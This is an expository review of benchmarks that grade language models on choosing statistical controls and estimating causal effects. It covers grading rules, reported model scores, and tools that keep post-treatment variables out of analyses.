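The gender quota study supplies two of the 174 questions that Sawarni and colleagues put to a language model in CausalReasoningBenchmark. They grade each answer separately for the design of the analysis, including its adjustment set, and for the estimate. An analysis that controls for a post-treatment variable therefore loses credit for its design even if its estimate happens to be close, while a bug in the code of a correctly designed analysis lowers only the grade for the estimate.

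### Published studies as exam questions

Most of the questions (120) come from political science articles. Sawarni and colleagues drew these from three projects that had re-analysed 67 published instrumental-variable studies, 44 regression discontinuity studies and 62 difference-in-differences studies. They kept studies with a clear, defensible design and enough documentation to reconstruct the analysis, so the questions are probably tidier than what a typical user would ask. The rest come from three textbooks, which supply all the questions on *conditional exogeneity*, the design in which treatment is as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for the right measured variables.

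The benchmark changed between versions, and the paper mixes old and new figures. Sawarni and colleagues describe 173 questions from 132 datasets but report results for 174. The share of correct designs is 79% in their abstract and 81.0% in their results tables, and the share of fully correct specifications is 34% in the abstract and 37.9% in the tables. The scores below come from the results tables.

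For each question, the system receives the question in plain English, a data file, and a text file describing the columns and the study. It must return an estimate, a standard error and an identification specification, which works like a form. Every form asks for the design, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome and the controls. Some designs need more:

- An instrumental-variable answer must name the instrument and state whether it was a randomised encouragement.
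- A regression discontinuity answer must name the variable that decides treatment, and its cutoff.
- A difference-in-differences answer must name the columns for time and for the units compared.

In the question about voting in November 2007 and January 2008, a campaign had sent mailings to randomly chosen households before the first election. The reference design is therefore an instrumental-variable design with the mailing as the instrument. The estimand is the *local average treatment effect*, the average effect among people whose November turnout the mailing changed. A system that compared November voters with non-voters would fail on the design, regardless of its estimate.

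### Two conditions for the controls

The grader requires an exact match for fields such as the treatment and outcome. That would be too strict for controls, because an analyst can often add a variable without doing any harm. Sawarni and colleagues instead keep two lists for each question and apply two conditions:

1. The answer must include every variable in the minimal sufficient adjustment set.
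2. The answer must include nothing from the list of bad controls.

In the training example from the first section, the required set contains only earlier earnings, and the bad controls are months employed and union membership. Suppose the file also records birthplace, which is unrelated to enrolment or pay. Four possible answers would score as follows.

| Controls in the answer | Required set included? | Bad controls avoided? | Controls correct? |
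|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier earnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier earnings and birthplace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier earnings and months employed | Yes | No | No |

A system could avoid every bad control by controlling for nothing, or include every required control by controlling for every column. It must therefore meet both conditions to show that it can tell required controls from bad ones.

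Grading against the lists can still fail a correct answer. Pearl's graph had four correct two-variable sets, each pairing X2 with another variable. If the reference set is X1 and X2, an analyst who chose X2 and X3 would fail for leaving out X1, while one who included all five candidate variables would pass. The rule therefore favours a system that controls for every pre-treatment column, which is often reasonable but doesn't require working out which columns matter.

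Whether a control biases the estimate can also depend on the other controls. Controlling only for attendance at the job fair biased the estimate. But if the file records distance from the training office, an analyst can control for both attendance and distance without bias, because controlling for distance blocks the path that controlling for attendance opens. Grading against a list of banned controls that includes attendance would also mark this valid analysis wrong.

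Sawarni and colleagues define the bad controls as "post-treatment variables, mediators, and colliders whose inclusion would bias the estimate". They don't explain how they drew up the lists, and the definition leaves some cases open. Knowing where the training office is, for example, is a post-treatment variable, but controlling for it does no harm, so people might disagree about whether to ban it.

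### Grading the number

Each question has a reference script, which produces a reference estimate and standard error. The grader builds a 95% confidence interval around the reference estimate and another around the system's estimate, and then calculates:

- the error, in absolute terms and as a percentage of the reference estimate
- whether the system's estimate lies inside the reference interval
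- whether the two intervals overlap, and the length they share as a fraction of the length they cover together (the *Jaccard index*)
- whether both intervals lead to the same conclusion about whether the effect is zero
- whether both exclude zero but have opposite signs, which Sawarni and colleagues call a particularly dangerous error.

These measures can miss a serious mistake if the reference estimate is imprecise. Suppose the training programme raises earnings by $3,000 and ambition plays no part. An analyst who controls for months employed removes the $1,800 of this effect that comes through months employed and reports $1,200, with a standard error of $300. The table compares this answer with a precise reference and an imprecise one.

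| | Reference standard error $500 | Reference standard error $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference interval | $2,020 to $3,980 | $1,040 to $4,960 |
| Error | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate inside the reference interval? | No | Yes |
| Intervals overlap? | No | Yes |
| Jaccard index | 0 | 0.17 |
| Same conclusion about zero? | Yes | Yes |

The analyst has made the same mistake in both columns. With the less precise reference, the answer passes every yes-or-no test, but the percentage error and the low Jaccard index would still reveal the mistake.

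The overlap test is lenient. In the judge experiment, controlling for ideological distance shrank the estimate by nearly three-quarters and moved it outside the original estimate's interval. The analysis would still pass, because the two intervals overlap between −0.138 and −0.127.

The grader can also rescale an estimate by a factor such as 0.1 or 100 if this brings it closer to the reference. This option is for unit mismatches, since a system may report 5 percentage points as 5.0 when the reference is 0.05. But rescaling without checking the units could also hide real bias. If a bad control cut the estimated effect of the training from $3,000 to $300, multiplying by 10 would make the estimate match the reference.

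### What GPT-5.3 got right

Sawarni and colleagues report results for one system, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 with reasoning turned on. They gave it each question in a single prompt and let it run Python on the data file.

| Check | Answers that passed | Share of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 141 | 81.0% |
| Estimand | 130 | 74.7% |
| Treatment | 152 | 87.4% |
| Outcome | 167 | 96.0% |
| Required controls included | 132 | 75.9% |
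| Bad controls avoided | 164 | 94.3% |
| Controls correct on both conditions | 123 | 70.7% |
| Fields specific to the design | 158 | 90.8% |
| Whole specification | 66 | 37.9% |
| Estimate inside the reference interval | 145 | 83.3% |

GPT-5.3 left out a required control in 42 answers and included a bad one in 10. A total of 51 answers had faulty controls, so one answer had both faults. The other nine answers with a bad control included every required control, so a reviewer who checked only for missing confounders would have found nothing wrong with them.

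Omission was therefore the more common error, by about four to one. The empty control sets in the two quota questions were omissions, and Sawarni and colleagues point out that the model did not make the opposite mistake of controlling for women's share of seats. They don't describe any of the ten bad controls it did include, so a reader can't tell whether these were mediators, colliders or something else.

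The adjustment set needs its own grade because a faulty set can still produce an estimate inside the reference interval. There were 51 faulty sets, but only 29 estimates fell outside the interval. Even if all 29 came from answers with faulty sets, a grader who checked only the estimate would have accepted at least 22 of the 51, or 43%.

That doesn't establish how often post-treatment bias goes unnoticed, because the results don't show how many of the ten answers with a bad control had acceptable estimates. The number could be anything from zero to ten. An acceptable estimate also doesn't mean that the true bias was small, because the reference interval may be wide.

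The headline figure of 37.9% is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.3 chooses controls. On regression discontinuity questions, it named the right design 95.5% of the time but got the whole specification right only 11.4% of the time, mostly because of the name it gave the estimand. In 28 of the 44 questions, it wrote "local average treatment effect" where the reference has "conditional average treatment effect", meaning the effect at the cutoff. Researchers often call this effect "local" too, so some of these failures are disagreements about vocabulary. The 70.7% for controls is more useful, though it also depends heavily on the mix of questions.

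### Where the faulty sets were

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many faulty control sets each design had.

| Design | Questions | Faulty control sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 19 | 28% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 1 | 2% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Conditional exogeneity | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Randomised experiment | 1 | 0 | 0% |

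Regression discontinuity rarely needs controls to remove bias, so an empty set of controls will usually pass. Excluding the regression discontinuity questions and the single experiment, the model chose acceptable controls in 79 of 129 cases (61%).

Much of the conditional-exogeneity result comes from 24 questions that use data from one study of whether specialist home visits improved infants' later cognitive scores. The reference answer requires adjusting for all 25 baseline covariates, such as birth weight and the mother's education. GPT-5.3 treated all 24 questions as randomised experiments, and Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions caused this error.

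Another explanation is that the model recognised the study. The original programme was a randomised trial, but the version of the data that researchers commonly use to test methods leaves out some of the treated families, so the treated and control groups are no longer comparable. A model that remembered the trial but didn't know about the omission would give this answer.

Sawarni and colleagues describe the 24 infant-health answers as having empty control sets, but by their own totals this can't be true of all 24. The model made errors in 28 conditional-exogeneity answers, and only 20 of these had faulty controls. The other eight had acceptable controls. Only four of the 28 answers were about anything other than infant health, so at least four of those eight were infant-health answers. That means between 16 and 20 of the infant-health answers had faulty controls.

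If the faulty infant-health sets were all omissions, the remaining 150 questions had between 22 and 26 omissions and at most ten inclusions. Omissions are still more common, but only by a little over two to one. Much of the original gap came from one misreading repeated across questions on nearly identical data.

The difference-in-differences questions have a milder form of the same problem, because most of those studies supply two questions each. An analyst who misunderstands a study will probably choose the wrong controls both times, as GPT-5.3 did with the quotas. The 174 answers therefore provide less independent evidence than 174 answers from separate studies would.

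### How much skill does 94.3% measure?

An answer with no controls can't contain a bad one, so the 94.3% includes some automatic passes. If 20 infant-health answers and the two quota answers had no controls, excluding them lowers the rate only slightly, to 93.4% (142 of 152). The regression discontinuity answers probably include more such cases, but Sawarni and colleagues don't give a count.

The more important unknown is how many data files contained a bad control. The description of the infant-health data lists 25 baseline covariates and the treatment, so even an analyst who controlled for every covariate might not have included a bad control. Suppose that only 50 of the 174 files contained one. Ten mistakes would then mean that the model chose a bad control in 20% of the files where it could, for a success rate of 80%. The real success rate could be higher or lower, depending on files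 that the published tables don't describe.

The same gap rules out a comparison with human researchers. Montgomery and colleagues found post-treatment conditioning in 46.7% of the experimental articles they checked, while GPT-5.3 included a bad control in 5.7% of its answers. The researchers who ran those experiments could choose from every variable in their surveys, while the model worked with files already prepared for a particular question. The 46.7% also includes articles that conditioned by dropping cases, not only those that added controls.

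Benchmark writers could solve the problem by adding a bad control to every file. *CausalGuard* (2026) tests such a variable on the infant-health data. It equals 0.3 times the treatment plus 0.4 times the outcome plus random noise, so it is post-treatment by construction. Forcing it into the adjustment set made the confidence intervals narrower but invalid. With one such column in each file, a grader would know that the column was a bad control and that every system had 174 chances to make the mistake.

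A planted column may be easier to spot than a real one. The file would have to describe the column's timing clearly enough for a careful analyst to reject it, as the experiment in *CausalGuard* did, but a description like "diagnostic score recorded after the outcome" nearly gives the answer away. A variable like union membership, which looks like an ordinary background characteristic, would make a better test.

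### Newer models and a test with known graphs

GPT-5.3 is no longer a leading model, so its scores are better evidence about the test than about what current systems can do. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark that generates its own data, provides some evidence on newer models. For each problem, a program turns a causal graph into a data file and a story about, say, farming. Because the graph is known, the grader can compute the correct answer instead of relying on a person's list.

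One task in CausalDS is to identify the variables an analyst must *not* control for. In the published example, a subsidy affects whether farmers irrigate, and irrigation affects soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which is unmeasured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The system can name the forbidden variables, answer that no adjustment set works but another method would, or answer that the data can't determine the effect. The subsidy is an instrument, but an instrument alone doesn't generally determine the average effect for everyone. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was claiming to identify an effect when the graph does not allow it, usually because of an instrument.

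On the harder exam, the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did much better than their predecessors, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse than the older Kimi K2.6. The table gives the pass rate on tasks with a single right answer, including tasks where the right answer is to abstain.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 69.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 90.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5.1: 85.4% |
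| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 78.5% | Kimi K3: 64.0% |

These scores pool many kinds of task, so they don't measure how well the models recognise forbidden controls. But the gains at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that GPT-5.3's results understate how well the best current models could do on the questions from published studies.

The two tests also require different skills. The stories in CausalDS describe every causal relationship, and all twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested recovered the graphs almost perfectly. Published data files come with no such story, so a model could be excellent at deducing that a mediator should not be controlled for and still not realise that last year's foreign aid might be one.

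### When experts disagree about the right controls

Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several defensible designs, but they provide only one reference answer. This is a problem for controls because the reference answer depends on an assumed causal graph. In *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, Okubo (2026) describes the choice of whether to call a variable a confounder or post-treatment as "a claim about the world, not about the data".

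Okubo's method is to write down several plausible graphs, find every valid adjustment set under each, and compare the resulting estimates. One application estimates how much union membership raises wages. Occupation and industry may affect who joins a union, which would make them confounders, or joining may affect where people end up working, which would make them mediators. A benchmark author would put occupation on the required list under the first view and on the banned list under the second, so the same answer would pass or fail depending on which view the author favoured.

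In that application, the disagreement about controls did not change the main conclusion. Okubo found a positive, statistically significant union premium under each of six graphs, although about one in five regressions gave a negative estimate when every combination of controls was pooled. Under a seventh graph, occupation is a confounder before people join a union and a mediator afterwards, so no set of controls in the data would work. The right response would then be to decline to estimate the effect by adjustment, but the form in CausalReasoningBenchmark has no way to record that response.

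Some requirements are much less open to dispute. Okubo also re-analysed data on a real job-training programme, where estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700, depending on the controls. The changes in sign came from regressions that left out earlier earnings, and Okubo found no causal account of who entered the programme that would justify leaving them out. Regressions that included earlier earnings, based on graphs that treated them as confounders, gave gains of around $1,000. Those graphs were compatible with an experimental benchmark once Okubo had matched the estimand to it.

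A grader can reasonably fail an answer to that question for omitting earlier earnings, but failing an answer to the union question for including occupation is harder to justify. The benchmark would be more informative if it marked contested controls and reported scores separately for the questions where experts agree.

The benchmark could also ask the system to state its causal graph, then check whether the controls are valid under that graph. This would separate two failures that the present rule combines. If a system calls occupation a mediator but controls for it while claiming to estimate the total effect, it has contradicted itself. If it instead calls occupation a confounder, controlling for it follows correctly from a debatable assumption. The graph would need its own grade, since otherwise a system could add unsupported arrows to justify any set of controls.

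Caetano and colleagues show that in panel studies, sometimes neither including nor excluding a variable is right. If quotas changed foreign aid, and aid also affects how health spending would have changed without quotas, then aid belongs on both of the grader's lists and no answer can pass.

### What the form leaves out

The form doesn't record which rows the analyst used. A system could name exactly the right controls for the training question and then estimate the effect only among people with jobs. Only the estimate could reveal this error, and the comparison with the reference interval is lenient.

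The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. The research articles are all from political science, though Sawarni and colleagues plan to add economics and epidemiology. The range matters for choosing controls because recognising a post-treatment variable requires knowing the subject. An analyst who knows that an election can change a candidate's fundraising may not know which blood test results a drug changes.

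Because the studies are published, a model may have read them during training. A model that remembers a study's controls can pass without working out why they belong, but that memory won't help it analyze a user's own data. Leban and colleagues generate new problems partly for this reason.

Finally, the controls listed on the form may not match those in the code. GPT-5.3 had to return both, but the checks that Sawarni and colleagues describe only compare the form with the reference specification and the number with the reference estimate. A system could list earlier earnings on the form, add months employed to the regression in its code, and still receive full marks for its adjustment set.

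## CauSciBench, CausalPitfalls and CausalVerify: what grading the number, the explanation or the code reveals

CausalReasoningBenchmark compares the controls a system lists with a reference. Three other recent tests rely more on how close the estimate is to a reference value, how well a written answer explains the causal problem, or whether the code produces the expected result when it runs. They differ in whether they would detect that an analyst had controlled for a variable like months employed, and in whether their results could show what went wrong.

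### Grading the variables and the number

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) contains more than 300 questions from published studies, textbook examples and invented scenarios. For each question, the system must choose a method and the variables, then estimate the effect. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

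One sample question asks how education affects earnings, using data from a 1993 study by the economist David Card. The reference analysis uses the presence of a four-year college in the person's county as an instrument, and finds that each year of education raises log wages by 0.132 (standard error 0.049). The file also records work experience, marital status and whether the person lives in a metropolitan area, all of which education can change. For example, someone who studies for an extra year will usually have a year less work experience at the same age.

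The 5% rule is strict for a question like this. It accepts estimates from 0.125 to 0.139, while the reference estimate's 95% confidence interval, 0.036 to 0.228, is more than 14 times as wide. An estimate with a large bias would rarely pass, but many defensible analyses that differ slightly from the published one would also fail.

Acharya and colleagues also score the choice of variables. The table gives the results for four OpenAI models on the published studies. The method score is an F1 score, which combines how often a model's choices are right with the share of the right choices it finds.

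| Model | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9% | 92.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0% | 94.7% | 51.9% |

The models nearly always identified the outcome, but got the controls right only about half the time. On choosing a method, o3 scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o-mini, but on choosing controls it scored only three points higher. *CauSciBench* identifies choosing a method as the key bottleneck in its abstract, and its poster adds choosing controls. The two choices are connected because the models often fell back on ordinary regression, which, on observational data, relies on the controls rather than on an instrument or cutoff.

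These are older models. The questions from published studies were the hardest, with GPT-5-mini's method score averaging 54 on them, compared with 82 on both the textbook and the invented questions. Acharya and colleagues attribute the difference to more variables, messier data and more complex designs in the published studies.

The poster gives a single percentage for controls, with no formula and no separate figures for omitted and harmful controls. The choice of formula greatly affects the score. Suppose the reference answer for a training study controls for earlier earnings, age and schooling. One analyst leaves out schooling. A second includes all three controls and adds months employed, and a third includes all three and adds birthplace. Here is how they would score under three common formulas.

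| Formula | Leaves out schooling | Adds months employed | Adds birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference set | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of reference controls included | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Controls on both lists, as a share of controls on either | 67% | 75% | 75% |

None of the formulas distinguishes controlling for months employed, which biases the estimate, from controlling for birthplace, which doesn't. Two of them rank the analyst who added the post-treatment control above the one who left out schooling. A grader needs a separate list of harmful controls to tell these mistakes apart, as in CausalReasoningBenchmark's two-part rule.

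The scores of 49% to 55% are therefore best read as a measure of how closely the models' controls matched the reference answers. They don't show how often the models chose a post-treatment variable. For questions based on published studies, a perfect match might not be desirable, because published analyses often condition on such variables.

### Grading the explanation

Unlike a number, a written answer can show why an analyst chose a control. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that grades such answers. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

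The benchmark has 15 challenges, each with five simulated data sets of more than 500 rows and five versions of the question. One challenge is Simpson's paradox, where a trend reverses once the analyst splits the data into groups. The easiest version of its question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Ten models answered twice, once by reading the data directly and once by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o then scored the answers with a rubric the models couldn't see.

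Three challenges involve mediators:

- **Confounded mediator.** A study-skills course affects physical activity, which affects test scores. Socioeconomic status affects both activity and scores, as ambition affects both months employed and earnings in the training example.
- **Chain of mediators.** A course improves coping skills, which build social support, which improves mental health.
- **Interaction.** An economic stimulus affects employment more when consumers are confident, and the stimulus itself affects their confidence.

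The table gives the average score of the ten models on these challenges, along with two others that bear on bad controls.

| Challenge | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded mediator | 50.9% | 41.0% |
| Chain of mediators | 39.4% | 35.4% |
| Interaction | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Selection on a collider | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Counterfactual prediction | 18.1% | 15.3% |

Running code did not help with mediation overall, and mediation was among the categories where code failed most often. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model overall, fell from 57.7% to 50.0% on the mediation challenges when it used code.

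Even a perfect mediation score would be little evidence that a model avoids wrongly controlling for variables the treatment has changed. Du and colleagues ask for direct and indirect effects, which can't be estimated without including the mediator in the analysis. A model that always controlled for mediators would do part of what these questions require, but would give the wrong answer to a user who wanted the total effect. The confounded-mediator challenge does test a related skill, because a model must notice the common cause of the mediator and the outcome to get full marks.

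The other two challenges come closer to testing for this error. In the collider challenge, two unrelated diseases both put people in hospital, so they appear related among hospital patients. Full marks require identifying the collider, correcting for the selection and concluding that there is no real association. The best model, o4-mini, scored only 36% without code and 48% with it. In an example from the counterfactual challenge, a drug's dose affects its concentration in the blood, which affects a therapeutic score. The concentration is the outcome, so the analyst must not control for the therapeutic score. However, the rubric also gives points for stating assumptions and predicting the right numbers, so a model can get a low total without making this mistake.

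Hints made a large difference across the benchmark. With code, o4-mini averaged 56.7% on the easiest versions and 32.8% on the hardest. The hardest versions are closer to what an ordinary user would ask, because a user who could name the right controls would need less help.

Du and colleagues also checked the automatic grader, GPT-4o, against three PhD students in statistics, who graded 150 answers, 25 from each of six categories. The gap between GPT-4o's score and the students' average score was, on average, 11% of the available points. It was largest for mediation, at 17%, and smallest in two other categories, at 5%.

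Du and colleagues consider this close enough to rely on the automatic grader. That is reasonable for broad comparisons, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many answers. It is less reassuring for a single answer about mediation. The models averaged only about 38% on these questions without code and 33% with it, so an average grading error of 17 points is about half a typical score.

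Another experiment shows how much models can rely on names. Du and colleagues simulated data on a drink and labelled it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whether the data showed benefit or harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, including when it was harmful. An analyst has to use names and descriptions to choose controls, but the size and direction of an effect should come from the data. A grader who reads only a fluent explanation may not notice that the model took its conclusion from the name.

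### Grading the code that runs

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) graded the result of running the model's code. In one experiment, seven models each wrote code to analyse 100 simulated data sets. Of the 700 scripts, 426 ran without error. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed verification, 40 because their estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because the grader could not extract an estimate.

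The 15.5% failure rate depends heavily on which models Zhang and colleagues included and how they scored them. An older Kimi model produced 35 of the 66 failures, and without it the rate falls to 31 of 381, or 8.1%. With all models included, tightening the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the rate to 27.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring after collecting most of the answers, which lowered the failure rate from 56.1% to 15.5%. They first compared each estimate with the effect they had built into the simulation, and later with the estimate a standard method gives on the same data set. The standard method's estimate differed from the built-in effect by at least 10% in 58 of the 100 cases. The later comparison seems fairer, because a correct analysis of a finite sample will rarely recover the true effect exactly. The models ranked in the same order under the first and last scoring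 methods.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about post-treatment controls. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures, they had no category for wrong controls. The common problems were reporting the wrong coefficient, reporting no effect, and using the wrong time window or scale. The experiment also left out matching, propensity scores, doubly robust methods and mediation analysis, where the choice of controls usually matters most.

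A grader shouldn't rely on the explanation alone. A simple keyword check found the right direction for the effect in the model's text for 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. A more careful reader would do better than a keyword check, but a plausible sentence about the direction of an effect is weak evidence that the code estimated the effect correctly.

A second experiment separates the choice of design from the code. Zhang and colleagues paired 23 published studies with simulated data sets that had the same structure, and tested nine models in three steps:

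1. The model reads a description of the study and commits to a design, including the controls, before seeing any data.
2. It receives its own design and a description of the simulated data's columns, and writes a script that runs on 20 versions of the data.
3. Separately, it receives the reference design and writes another script for the same data.

The scoring here is much stricter than the 50% tolerance. The estimate must be within half a standard error of the reference estimate, and the model's standard error must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference standard error. The models succeeded on 15.0% of the data sets with their own designs and on 51.5% with the reference design.

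Part of this improvement may come from the instructions supplied with the reference design rather than from the design itself. Those instructions covered units, which rows to use and how to calculate standard errors. It is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better controls. The form has a field for controls, but that field doesn't affect whether a design passes, so a model could commit to a post-treatment control and still pass the design check.

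The references are also open to question, because Zhang and colleagues built them with Claude models and two of the nine models tested were Claude models. Without those two, success still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. But on the last two of six pairs added later, all of the improvement came from the Claude models.

When Zhang and colleagues graded designs, only 23 of 187 (12.3%) at first had no serious mismatch with the reference. The pass rate rose to 74.9% after they discarded 318 mismatches on details that a model could not have worked out from the description it received. The same problem arises in grading adjustment sets when a column's description doesn't say whether the treatment came first.

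### One wage error under four scoring rules

These tests differ in how close an estimate must be to the reference, and data on the gender wage gap can show how much that matters. Hünermund and colleagues estimated the gap in six survey years by ordinary regression, then again using double selection with marital status among the candidate controls. If we take the ordinary regressions as the reference and assume that marital status is a bad control, which is plausible but not certain, would a grader who sees only the estimates notice that the second analysis included it?

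The table works through 1981 and 2009, the years with the smallest and largest percentage differences.

| | 1981 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference estimate | −0.249 | −0.157 |
| Reference standard error | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Estimate with marital status | −0.270 | −0.179 |
| Difference | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Difference as a share of the reference | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Largest difference allowed by the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors) | 0.031 | 0.029 |
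| Largest difference allowed by a 50% tolerance | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Largest difference allowed by a 5% tolerance | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Largest difference allowed by half a standard error | 0.008 | 0.008 |

In all six years, the estimate that controls for marital status passes the two lenient rules and fails the two strict ones.

Stricter rules alone may not be enough to improve the benchmarks. Hünermund and colleagues also ran double selection without marital status, which provides estimates for comparison. The next table counts how many of the six estimates pass each rule.

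| Rule | Without marital status | With marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the reference 95% interval | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Within 50% of the reference | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Within 5% of the reference | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Within half a standard error of the reference | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The strict rules reject every estimate that controls for marital status, but they also reject the 1981 and 2011 estimates that leave it out, which miss the reference by 7.6% and 6.2%. Those two analyses start from the same 50 controls as the reference but let an algorithm choose among the controls and their interactions. A grader who saw only the 1981 errors, 7.6% without marital status and 8.4% with it, could not tell that one analysis had an extra control, but a grader who saw the list of controls could.

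There is still a good reason to prefer a strict rule when the system and the reference use the same data. A 95% confidence interval allows for the different people who might have ended up in the survey. Here, both analyses use the same people, so a difference of 0.02 must come from how they analysed the data, not from sampling. The interval is therefore too wide for comparing the two results, although it is still the right measure of uncertainty about the wage gap itself.

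Checking the estimate cannot detect a bad control that leaves it unchanged, however tight the tolerance. Months employed was such a control in the version of the training simulation where the two errors cancelled out.

### The right controls do not guarantee the right number

Users need a correct estimate, and grading the adjustment set alone can't ensure one, because an analyst can choose the right controls and still get the number wrong. This happened in an early version of Zhang and colleagues' test. On a regression discontinuity task, all nine models wrote code that ran, but models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428. The error came from how they applied a standard software routine to data that covered only part of the range. A grader who checked only the controls would have missed it, and so would a user who trusted the answer because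 two models agreed.

Zhang and colleagues object more generally that a correct design is not sufficient, because the models failed on 48.5% of the data sets even with the reference design. That is true, but most of those failures seem to have been scripts that didn't run. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran with both its own design and the reference design, success rose from 35.9% with the former to 98.5% with the latter. These cases leave out the models and tasks with the most coding trouble, so they are not a random sample. Still, they suggest that once the code ran, a wrong number usually came from the design or the conventions that accompanied it.

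The setup also made coding failures more likely than in normal use, because each model had one attempt, a limit on answer length and only a few software libraries. An agent that can read error messages and try again would fix many of these failures, but controlling for the wrong variable produces no error message.

A small pilot with GPT-5.6, which is newer than the nine models in the main experiment, suggests the same thing. It covered six of the pairs, one of which Zhang and colleagues excluded when grading the model's own design.

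| GPT-5.6's own design | Pairs | Data sets where the code ran | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious mistakes | 3 | 59 of 60 | 59 |
| Four serious mistakes | 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Five serious mistakes | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

With the reference design, GPT-5.6 got every data set right in all six pairs. In the pair with four mistakes, its code ran without errors but produced 20 wrong answers, so checking that the code ran would not have caught them. Six pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that design becomes the main source of error as models get better at coding.

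The main experiment did not include the newest models. The closest recent evidence is the gains that Leban and colleagues found for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, but their exam supplies the causal story.

A benchmark should report separate grades for the controls and the estimate. If the controls are right but the estimate is wrong, the developer should look for a mistake in the code, the sample or the units. The grader should also read the controls from the script, not only from the system's list. Zhang and colleagues have released the scripts from their paired experiment, so other researchers could check which controls the models actually used.

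## Agents with time limits, fixed plans and human review: attempts to prevent the error

A benchmark can detect a bad control only after a system has chosen it, but three systems from 2026 try to intervene earlier. An agent for randomised experiments lets a language model build controls only from events before a person entered the study. Netflix's oci-agent uses the controls a human analyst has listed and leaves a record for the analyst to review. ARGUS reads finished studies and looks for weak assumptions, including bad controls.

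### A separate cutoff for each customer

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for experiments on the users of large databases. Randomisation already deals with confounding, so controls are used only to make the estimate more precise. The language model proposes short programs that compute controls from each person's history, such as the number of orders in the 90 days before they entered the experiment.

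Suppose the treatment is free delivery, starting on the day a customer enters the experiment. Two customers ordered on the same four dates, but one entered on 1 March and the other on 15 March. The program may count these orders:

| Order date | Customer who entered on 1 March | Customer who entered on 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Counted | Counted |
| 20 February | Counted | Counted |
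| 6 March | Excluded | Counted |
| 18 March | Excluded | Excluded |

The control equals 2 for one customer and 3 for the other. Free delivery may have prompted the first customer's order on 6 March, but not the second customer's. In the quota study, the control was lagged by one year, so its date moved forward with each row and soon passed the start of the quota. The cutoff here stays at the customer's entry date however long the experiment lasts.

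The model can't override the cutoff. It writes each program in a restricted format that requires time windows to end by the entry date. Ordinary software then checks the program, writes the database query and leaves out any event after that date. The model chooses only the tables, windows and calculations.

Without the cutoff, the agent would tend to choose bad controls, because it keeps a program if adding it improves predictions of the next batch's outcomes. In the training simulation, savings at the end of the year would improve those predictions a lot. He and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased whatever the model proposes, provided the agent fixes the analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes. But the proof also assumes that the treatment can't change the controls. If a program could use months employed, the agent's formula would give 0.5 in the simulation instead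 of 1.5, even if the agent fixed the analysis in advance.

In a study by He and colleagues, twelve language models completed ten tasks from eight real databases. On average, their confidence intervals were 13% to 17% narrower than intervals calculated without controls, depending on the model. The intervals contained the true effect 93.5% of the time, and about 95% of the time in a larger check with two of the models. In experiments with no effect, models that could try ten analyses on the same data reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time. Fixing each batch's analysis in advance lowered this rate to 6.8%, about the same as the rate for the models' first attempts (7.5%).

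These results support fixing the analysis in advance, but they don't test the cutoff. He and colleagues took old records, assigned an imaginary treatment at random and added a known effect to the outcomes. Nobody received the treatment, so it could not have changed any orders in the database. A program that ignored the cutoff and read orders from the outcome period would have predicted the outcome very accurately and still recovered the right effect. A test of the cutoff would need data in which the treatment changes some later events as well as the outcome, and would compare the agent's estimates with the cutoff on and off.

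### Where a time rule falls short

In a randomised experiment, it is safe to control for any variable fixed before the lottery, but in observational data the same rule would allow controlling for attendance at the job fair, which is the bad control in the M-graph.

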